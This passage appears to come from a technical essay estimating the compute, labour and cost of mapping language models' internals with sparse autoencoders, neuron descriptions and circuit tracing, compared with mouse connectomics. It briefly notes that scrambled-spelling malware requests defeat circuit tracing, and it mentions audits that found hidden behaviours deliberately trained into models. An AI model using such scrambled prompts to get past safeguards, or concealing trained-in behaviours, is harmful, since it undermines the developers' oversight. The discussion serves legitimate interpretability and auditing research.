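| 1 billion features, one layer | 2×10²⁴ | 8 trillion | $3.6 million |
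| 1 billion features at each of 100 layers | 2×10²⁶ | 800 trillion | $360 million |

Every figure except the 40 billion tokens is an assumption. The compute needed would grow in proportion to *d*, which is probably larger in frontier models, since a plain transformer with 100 layers of this width has only about 20 billion parameters.

The dollar figures are probably too low as well, judging by a real run. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 500 million tokens. The formula gives 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour on the assumed chip. Each run took about 12 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older chip with roughly a third of the H100's peak speed. The slower chip explains part of the gap, and running the language model to produce the activations probably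 explains more. Even so, a dictionary of this size costs a few tens of dollars, so a university group can train dozens.

Storage is a smaller burden than compute. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer over 40 billion tokens fill about 330 terabytes, and those of 100 layers fill 33 petabytes. That is about 16 times the size of the MICrONS image data for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and about a fifteenth of what a whole mouse brain would produce. A team can avoid storing the activations by training on them as the model produces them.

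### What the 2024 dictionaries left out

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. When they replaced that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The dictionary still scored 98.2% on "loss recovered", so that score can be misleading.

They also measured how the error fell as dictionaries grew. A smooth curve fitted the results much better once they added a constant, which they had not expected to need. The constant represents the share of the activations that no dictionary of this kind would capture, however large. One possible reason for it is that the activations contain some other kind of structure, or noise that no list of features can compress.

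The table uses their published formula to calculate the size of the remainder with 128 active features per token. The last two rows are extrapolations well beyond the sizes they trained.

| Features | Share of the variation in activations left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

By this formula, expanding the dictionary from 16 million features to about a billion would reduce the unexplained share by only three percentage points, because most of what remains at 16 million is the constant part. The expansion would take at least 60 times the compute, and any rare concepts it added would barely affect this measure.

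Templeton and colleagues were more concerned with those rare concepts. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each explained at least 65% of the variation, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The size of dictionary needed to capture a concept depended largely on how often the concept appeared in the training text. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the team expected to need about a billion working features.

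Not all the features in a dictionary work, because many die during training and never score above zero again. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, which left some 12 million. The compute spent on the dead ones was wasted. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their 16-million dictionary by changing the encoder's starting point and adding a training term that puts dead features to use.

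Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model. Even the 2×10²⁶ FLOP in the example may be too low, because wider dictionaries also need more text. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. If that continued from 16 million features to a billion, training would need 14 times as many tokens, or about 570 billion. The full set of 100 dictionaries would then take nearly 3×10²⁷ FLOP, which would cost about $5 billion at the assumed prices. That is less than the low end of Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse connectome, but the connectome would remain valid, whereas a new model would need new dictionaries.

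Another reason to think 40 billion tokens would be too few is that some concepts are rare. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only 40 times, which gives an autoencoder very few examples to learn a feature from.

### Does the cost grow faster than the model?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* leaves open whether the compute that dictionaries require, relative to the size of the model, rises or falls as models grow. The answer depends on the quantities in the formula.

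Each layer of a plain transformer has about 12d² parameters, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or 72d² FLOP per layer per token. Training a dictionary with F features takes 12·F·d FLOP per token, which is F/(6d) times as much as training the layer it describes. When *d* is 4,096, the two are equal at about 25,000 features, and a 16-million-feature dictionary takes nearly 700 times as much compute per token as the layer.

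Dictionary training offsets some of this compute by using less text. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens and the dictionaries on 40 billion, 250 times fewer, then dictionaries with 16 million features for every layer would take about 2.7 times as much compute to train as the model. With a billion features per layer, they would take about 160 times as much. For a model of this shape, Templeton and colleagues' expectation that the dictionaries would take more compute than the model holds well before a billion features per layer.

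If the number of features needed grows in proportion to *d*, and the text used for both kinds of training grows at the same rate, the compute for training dictionaries stays the same relative to the compute for training the model. This ratio rises if the number of features needed grows faster than *d*. Gao and colleagues tested dictionaries on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. This suggests that the ratio rises with model size, but they measured reconstruction error at one layer, and nobody has shown that the number of concepts in a model follows the same trend.

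### Cheaper training and larger suites

The factor of 12 assumes that the computer multiplies every entry in both tables, most of them by zero. With TopK, only the *k* active features need decoding, and only their entries need correcting. Only the encoder's first pass, at 2Fd, still involves every feature. Skipping the rest would reduce the FLOP to about a sixth, if it didn't slow the chips down.

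Avoiding the full encoder pass as well saves even more compute. Gao and colleagues suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design from language models, in which a small router sends each token to one of many blocks. Switch autoencoders apply this design to dictionaries. If a billion features were split among 1,000 blocks, each token would be compared with only a million of them, and the compute per token would fall nearly 1,000-fold. But if tokens about London go to several blocks, each block may have to learn its own London feature, so a billion entries would describe fewer than a billion concepts.

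Low-precision training stores each number in fewer bits. The FLOP count stays the same, but chips do more low-precision operations per second and the dictionary takes up less memory. For a dictionary with trillions of entries, memory can matter as much as speed. Halving the bits might roughly halve the price of training, a much smaller saving than routing would give.

Published suites of dictionaries have mostly expanded by covering more layers rather than by adding features to each dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The company reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion dictionary parameters. The stored data is about a fifth of what a whole mouse brain would produce, though the Gemma 3 models are well below the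 frontier. By the arithmetic above, a trillion parameters is enough for only about seven dictionaries of 16 million features. There are fewer public dictionaries for much larger models. Goodfire's 2025 dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, cover a single layer.

### Do dictionaries find real structure?

All these estimates assume that a larger dictionary captures more of what the model actually represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in two ways.

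First they built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, combining about 20 at a time. Some features were very common and others very rare. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four explained 71% of the variation, which would normally count as a good result, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all from the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so rarity seems to explain why it missed so many in the first test.

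OpenAI used TopK on GPT-4, which is some reassurance about that dictionary. But the artificial setup gave the autoencoders the correct width and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. The test supports Templeton and colleagues' view that common concepts take little compute to capture and rare ones take a lot. It also shows that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction while missing nearly all the rare concepts.

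The second test used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. It compared ordinary dictionaries with three versions whose training was restricted, scoring them all on four standard evaluations. In the first version, the feature directions were fixed at random. In the second, they could move only a limited distance from a random start. In the third, the encoder stayed random.

| Test | Fully trained | Handicapped |
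|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that track a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results suggest that the usual tests can't show whether a dictionary has found the model's own concepts. They don't show that trained dictionaries are useless, because the handicapped ones still learned something. For example, the directions that could move only a limited distance could still turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept, and turning it 37 degrees toward that concept can raise their similarity to about 0.6.

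The same worry extends beyond autoencoders. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for making many comparisons at once, it found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects reports that sparse autoencoders and other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends that researchers test each explanation against a stated alternative and report how uncertain it is.

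A weak quality test is a nuisance for a dictionary that costs $60,000. It would matter far more for one that cost hundreds of millions, because the team couldn't tell whether the money had bought new concepts or only a closer fit.

### Reading the neurons instead

Using the model's existing neurons as the parts takes the least compute. If each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as *d*, a common ratio, the 100-layer model in the example has about 1.6 million neurons, compared with 100 billion features if each layer had a billion. This approach also requires no training. One run of the model over 10 billion tokens of text would record every neuron in every layer and take about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the compute for one 16-million-feature dictionary. Most of the remaining compute goes to describing the neurons.

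In 2024, interpreting neurons directly seemed a poor way to avoid the compute needed to train a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features much easier to explain. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the dictionary revealed something that single neurons didn't show. Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers had been reading neurons incorrectly.

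Arora and colleagues, who found that neurons are as sparse a basis as features, tested both on a narrow task in Llama 3.1 8B. The model must choose the verb form that agrees with a sentence's subject, such as "is" or "are". The team used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each neuron contributed to the choice. On 40 new pairs, keeping the roughly 200 highest-scoring neurons and setting all the others to their average values preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it.

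Two changes in method produced this result. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after a final step mixes the neurons together. Reading the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of scoring contributions closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries, and needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten.

The comparison used a simple task, subject-verb agreement, and dictionaries from a public suite with only eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. A much wider dictionary might have done better. But Arora and colleagues also got supporting results on two Gemma models, and on a harder problem in which Llama has to work out which state a city is in before it can name the state's capital.

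Cammarata makes a broader claim in an essay he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. His first evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that helped convince the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, raised the share to 99% to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. In the smaller versions, neurons represented coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones.

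He estimates that in language models roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons expanding what they detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it a mixture of unrelated patterns.

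He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are the only figures for neurons in models near frontier size. They come from preliminary audits, and the results depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. Including weak activations tends to add related topics. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds a little to MAGA hats.

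Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, so switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits the neuron took part in. Most neurons had either a single group or one dominant group.

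Their tests of agent-written descriptions differ in difficulty. The 95% accuracy came from telling passages that activate a neuron apart from random text, and a vague description could do well on that test. The simulation test, where a description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, covered only strong activations. In a third test, a model used the description to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is harder to do with a description that only fits the examples its author saw.

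The 92.2% figure covers only some of the neurons that run on each token. Qwen's model is a mixture of experts, so a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, but one shared block also runs on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, reports that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and left the shared block untouched. With the shared block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same loss.

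The reply also includes a test of why the neurons look so selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them with the router did, so some of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the grouping rather than the neurons. This test has not yet been run on Goodfire's model, and the result may not carry over because that model's router depends less on which token it receives. The reply also reports that, across 23 open models, larger ones use more neurons per token.

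Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, addressed two older objections besides the one about unrelated concepts. The first was that the meaning of a neuron's output might change from layer to layer, so researchers would have to work out the meanings again for each layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed this, as they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

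Describing every neuron would give researchers a complete list of the MLPs' parts, but they would still have to work out, case by case, which combinations of neurons represent which rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues wanted a billion features so that each rare concept would have its own entry. A model with 1.6 million neurons has too few for that, so it must represent most rare concepts as combinations. The list of neurons would also leave out attention, as many dictionaries do.

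Neurons are already useful without such a list. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

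All the published evidence comes from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post responding to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the companies that build closed models can say whether the methods work on those models' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same tests on their own frontier models with far less compute than it takes to train a wide dictionary.

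## How much labour does it take to label features and trace circuits?

After training a dictionary, researchers have to label its features and work out how they combine to produce a particular output. If a person spent ten minutes on each feature, a million features would take about 83 person-years. In 2023 researchers began using language models to label features. Tracing a circuit still took hours of skilled work per prompt in 2025, though newer tools automate parts of it.

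### How one model labels another

Most automated labelling follows a method that OpenAI researchers applied to the neurons of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The steps are the same for features. The researchers ran GPT-2 on a body of text and recorded where a neuron fired. GPT-4 read those passages, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description, such as "references to films, characters and entertainment". Then a model that had only the description predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 means a perfect match and a score near 0 means the description was no help.

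With its announcement, OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Scores rose when a larger model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its first attempt, but GPT-4 still did worse than people at this. The method also worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe. This could make frontier models harder to label, but the result comes from labelling neurons with a 2023 model and may not hold for features or newer labellers.

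### What a million labels cost

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a cheaper version of the method and estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, so the estimated cost fell 24- to 150-fold in little more than a year.

Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. OpenAI's test, usually called simulation, needs a prediction for every token. EleutherAI replaced it with simpler questions. In detection, a model reads the description and several passages, then judges which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. The table gives EleutherAI's estimates per million features, with each feature scored on only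 five examples.

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the description | $160 | $3,400 |
| Scoring by detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Scoring by simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Five examples is a light check. A follow-up from the same group, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), scored each feature on 100 passages. Writing the descriptions cost $200 per million features, and scoring them with an open Llama model cost roughly 30 times as much, about $5,900 by detection or $6,800 by fuzzing.

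At these prices, labels for the previous section's dictionary of 16 million features would cost about $3,200 to write and $94,000 to $108,000 to check, compared with about $60,000 of chip time to train the dictionary. With a billion features at each of 100 layers, writing the labels would cost $20 million and checking them around $600 million, compared with $360 million for training. Labelling the same model's 1.6 million neurons would cost about $320, and checking those labels about $10,000. Researchers can instead score a sample of the labels to estimate their average quality, but this doesn't identify all the wrong ones.

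Rare features are also harder to label, because the labeller needs examples. Paulo and colleagues showed their labeller 40 passages for each feature, taken from 10 million tokens of text. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never fired in that text and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Using longer passages, or text closer to what the dictionary was trained on, cut the share that never fired to between 1% and 5%. Still, finding 40 examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens, 4,000 times as much text as they used.

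### Where the labels go wrong

By 2024 labels written by Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's, according to Paulo and colleagues, though EleutherAI's human baseline came from one researcher labelling 35 features. Paulo and colleagues also compared automatic scoring methods with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. A label's score is therefore a fair guide to whether a person would accept it, but the score will be wrong for many individual labels.

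Simulation also rarely caught descriptions that were too broad, because researchers usually ran it only on passages where the feature fires. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word stop" is too broad, but it still predicts the activations well on those passages. The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. Labellers given only a feature's strongest activations write narrow descriptions that fail on weaker ones, while labellers given the whole range sometimes write descriptions too vague to be useful.

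A label can also miss what a feature does to the model's output, because the texts that activate the feature may reveal little about that effect. EleutherAI's labeller first described one feature in a small model as firing on function words and punctuation. Given the tokens that the feature makes more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself", it changed the description to pronouns for a female subject.

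*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons in two ways. One test was whether the neuron fires on all the texts that mention the described concept and on no others. The other was whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts. EleutherAI found a similar weakness a year later, when it had a model write new sentences from descriptions of features. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the sentences activated the feature.

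People make these mistakes as well. Ameisen and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's circuit tracing, usually found human labels more reliable than automated ones. Yet when they labelled addition features from ordinary text alone, they labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it actually detects a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. They caught the error because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when the feature fired. They point out that such mistakes must be much more common among, for example, dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request, where no complete list of cases exists.

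### Tracing a circuit for one prompt

Circuit tracing tries to show how labelled features work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published the method in two papers, one by Ameisen and colleagues describing the technique and one applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The work begins with a cross-layer transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder that stands in for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

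ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

Here *a* holds the activations of the features that read from a given layer, and each *W* is a table that converts them into a contribution to the output at layer ℓ. Training makes this sum match the real MLP output while keeping few features active.

Circuits are shorter when they are traced with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to many layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one concept can appear as a long chain of near-identical features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, such a chain was seven steps long, and the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. In a pair of graphs for one prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. The shorter circuits may be less accurate, because the real model may well repeat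 the step at each layer.

The replacement model, which uses features in place of every MLP, matched the 18-layer model's next token in only half of the test cases. To study one prompt, the team therefore corrects the replacement model by adding back the difference between the real and predicted MLP output at every layer and token, and by fixing the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original output but may compute it differently, so the team treats its findings as hypotheses.

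With attention held fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation times a constant weight. The input to any feature is the sum of these effects. The team calculates them all and draws an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error corrections and the possible outputs.

Even short prompts can produce millions of connections, so the team prunes the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. Pruning more leaves less work for a person but makes the graph less complete. On one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than unexplained error. Pruning to 55 nodes, the default, lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

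A researcher then reads the features and groups those that play the same role on this prompt. For example, three features might respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts, when all that matters for the acronym is that the word starts with D. The team tried several automatic methods but found none that covered the range of groupings they needed. In 2025, reading and grouping features by hand took most of the labour.

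### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

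In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. The two paths meet in features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to the answer, so the model seems to use the route through Texas and the shortcut at the same time.

The team then tested the graph on the original model. They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they switched off the Texas features and switched on California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered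 "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence for the middle step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the graph, because these tests change whole groups of features at once, and the team tries several ranges of layers and reports the one with the largest effect. In a broader check, making the same change to the corrected replacement model and the real model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical effects would score 1). The effects became less similar over the following layers.

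### How often it works, and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes that reveal only a small part of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

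If each attempt takes two hours, whether or not it succeeds, researchers spend about eight hours for each prompt they explain. The real figure may be lower, since they probably abandon hopeless graphs sooner. Eight hours is a fifth of the 40 hours it takes to proofread the local axon of a mouse pyramidal neuron, but there is no limit to the number of possible prompts, while a mouse has a fixed number of neurons.

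Many of the failures come from attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, but not that the model looked for what had followed "Aunt" the last time. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

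Unexplained error is another cause. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, left about 22% of the MLP outputs unreconstructed by the team's measure, with 235 features active on an average token. The part it does reconstruct is usually enough to trace something. But when the team gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. This failure matters because people who want to get around a model's safeguards write odd prompts on purpose.

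The graphs also show only active features, although sometimes a feature matters because it stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To see this, the team had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

The most important limit for anyone hoping for a complete map is that each graph covers only one prompt. The team found twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but there was none. Each feature covered some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries divided them more finely among features. Explaining a thousand prompts may therefore not reveal a general rule.

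The transcoder contains fixed weights between features that hold for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues compare them to a connectome. Most of these weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that never fire together can have a large weight between them that never affects what the model does. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active removes much of this clutter, but it also hides cases where one feature regularly keeps another switched off. The approach worked best on a narrow subject, two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, where most of the connections among the 2,931 relevant features made sense.

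### Automating the graphs

Much of the tracing no longer needs a specialist. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes a graph from a single prompt, prunes and displays it, and runs the interventions. Earlier open tools needed a purpose-built dataset and had reached models of 2 billion parameters, while circuit-tracer handles models of 14 billion. Users can also trace circuits on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, without writing code. The library requires transcoders that have already been trained, and its users still label and group the features themselves. Long prompts remain a problem because the number of active features grows with the length of the text, and the table of connections between them grows with the square of that number.

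Two projects from 2026 automate the labelling and grouping. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with neurons rather than transcoder features. It calculates which input tokens drive each neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes, then groups neurons that match on both. One language model writes a description of each group and another scores it by prediction, as in OpenAI's method. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens are not enough to explain why a neuron fires, so labels based only on nearby text can miss the cause. The system also found groups of neurons through which one prompt gets the model to give harmful medical advice. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

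Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini described each feature in a pruned graph and then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. They estimate that the same job would take one to two researcher-hours by hand.

Both teams compared their labels with human ones. Patel and colleagues used 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B, and the ADAG team used questions like the Dallas one.

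| Test | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: pick the group's feature from ten descriptions (chance is 10%) | 67% | 81–83% |
| Patel and colleagues: pick the texts that activate the group (chance is 50%) | 82% | 82% |
| ADAG: predict which input tokens drive the group (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ADAG: predict which outputs the group promotes (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

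Automation's two clear wins are somewhat weaker than they look. In the top row, GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions and the test also used descriptions, which favours its groups. ADAG generates several descriptions of each group and keeps the best-scoring one. In the remaining rows, automated and human labels score about equally. Some individual automated labels were much worse than the human ones. For the group that promotes "Austin", for example, ADAG's description of the input scored 0.44, against 0.67 for the human description.

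Patel and colleagues also ran 100 questions of the Dallas type, half about US states and half about countries. Their pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, the pipeline missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong.

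This is a favourable test, because researchers already knew what a correct graph should look like. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. GPT-5 mini's input didn't include which layer or token a feature belonged to, or how features influenced one another, all of which human tracers rely on.

An open-ended search gives a better idea of the labour that remains. The same team annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each one was. People then reviewed the top ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text mentions no water, and the model then wrote about the Flathead River, so it seems to have already been representing a river. Annotating 1,000 graphs by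 hand would take half a person-year to a full one, while the pipeline would do it for about $50. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so it is unknown how many interesting ones the filter discarded.

These pipelines follow a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent decides which experiment to run next. Paulo and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents ran repeated experiments on neurons in vision models to find the best description, and Goodfire's 2026 neuron descriptions also came from agents. Anthropic has used agents for whole investigations. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the news feed of Anthropic's interpretability team, lists a July 2025 note on agents that use interpretability tools, among others, to audit models for alignment problems. Such an audit looks for particular bad behaviour and doesn't need to map the model.

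### The remaining human work

In both connectomics and interpretability, automation reduced the labour of producing results before it reduced the labour of checking them. Connectomics software now traces most of a neuron and leaves people to correct its mistakes, while in interpretability, language models write the feature labels and people decide whether to believe them.

Checking works differently in the two fields, though. A proofreader who doubts a join between two pieces of axon can usually find the answer by going back to the images. A researcher who doubts a feature's label has no such record, and can only test the label on more text or change the feature and see what happens. These tests are easy to automate, as Patel and colleagues' 100 questions show, so machines could take over much of the checking as well. Deciding whether a graph has left out something important is harder to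 automate, since it usually takes someone who suspects what is missing.

Corrections could also improve the tools, as they do in connectomics. Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to train better labellers, and ADAG already uses a version of Llama trained to write descriptions. However, if overly broad labels score well, this training would teach the labeller to write more of them.

There seems to be no reliable published count of the people who do this work. Author lists give only a rough idea of team size, since some authors will have worked on a project part-time. Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers share 27 authors, while circuit-tracer and ADAG have four each and Patel's paper has three. The largest connectome projects each involved well over a hundred researchers. If all 27 of Anthropic's authors had traced circuits full-time for 2,000 hours a year, at two hours a prompt, they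 would have covered about 27,000 prompts a year and gained insight into roughly 7,000 of them.

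## How much more is there to map in each new model?

The costs so far apply to a model of a fixed size. Developers replace their frontier models every few weeks or months, and the extra work of mapping each new one depends on which quantities have grown. Four matter, and they grow at different speeds: the compute used for training, the number of parameters, the number of concepts the model represents, and the number of components (neurons or features) it uses on a single token.

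| Quantity | Mapping cost that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Training compute | None directly |
| Parameters | Running the model to record its activations; describing its neurons |
| Concepts represented | Training and labelling a dictionary wide enough to hold them |
| Components used per token | Tracing a circuit for one prompt |

Training compute is the measure of model growth with the best public figures, but it is the least closely tied to how much there is to map. A developer can double it by training the same network on twice as much text, which adds no neurons.

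### Compute, algorithms and capability

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve.

The fivefold figure relies partly on outside estimates, because leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, is a rare disclosure. It reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress.

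That is far below the trend. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If compute grew fivefold a year from there, the largest runs would use nearly 2×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, almost 20 times the ceiling for most Claude models.

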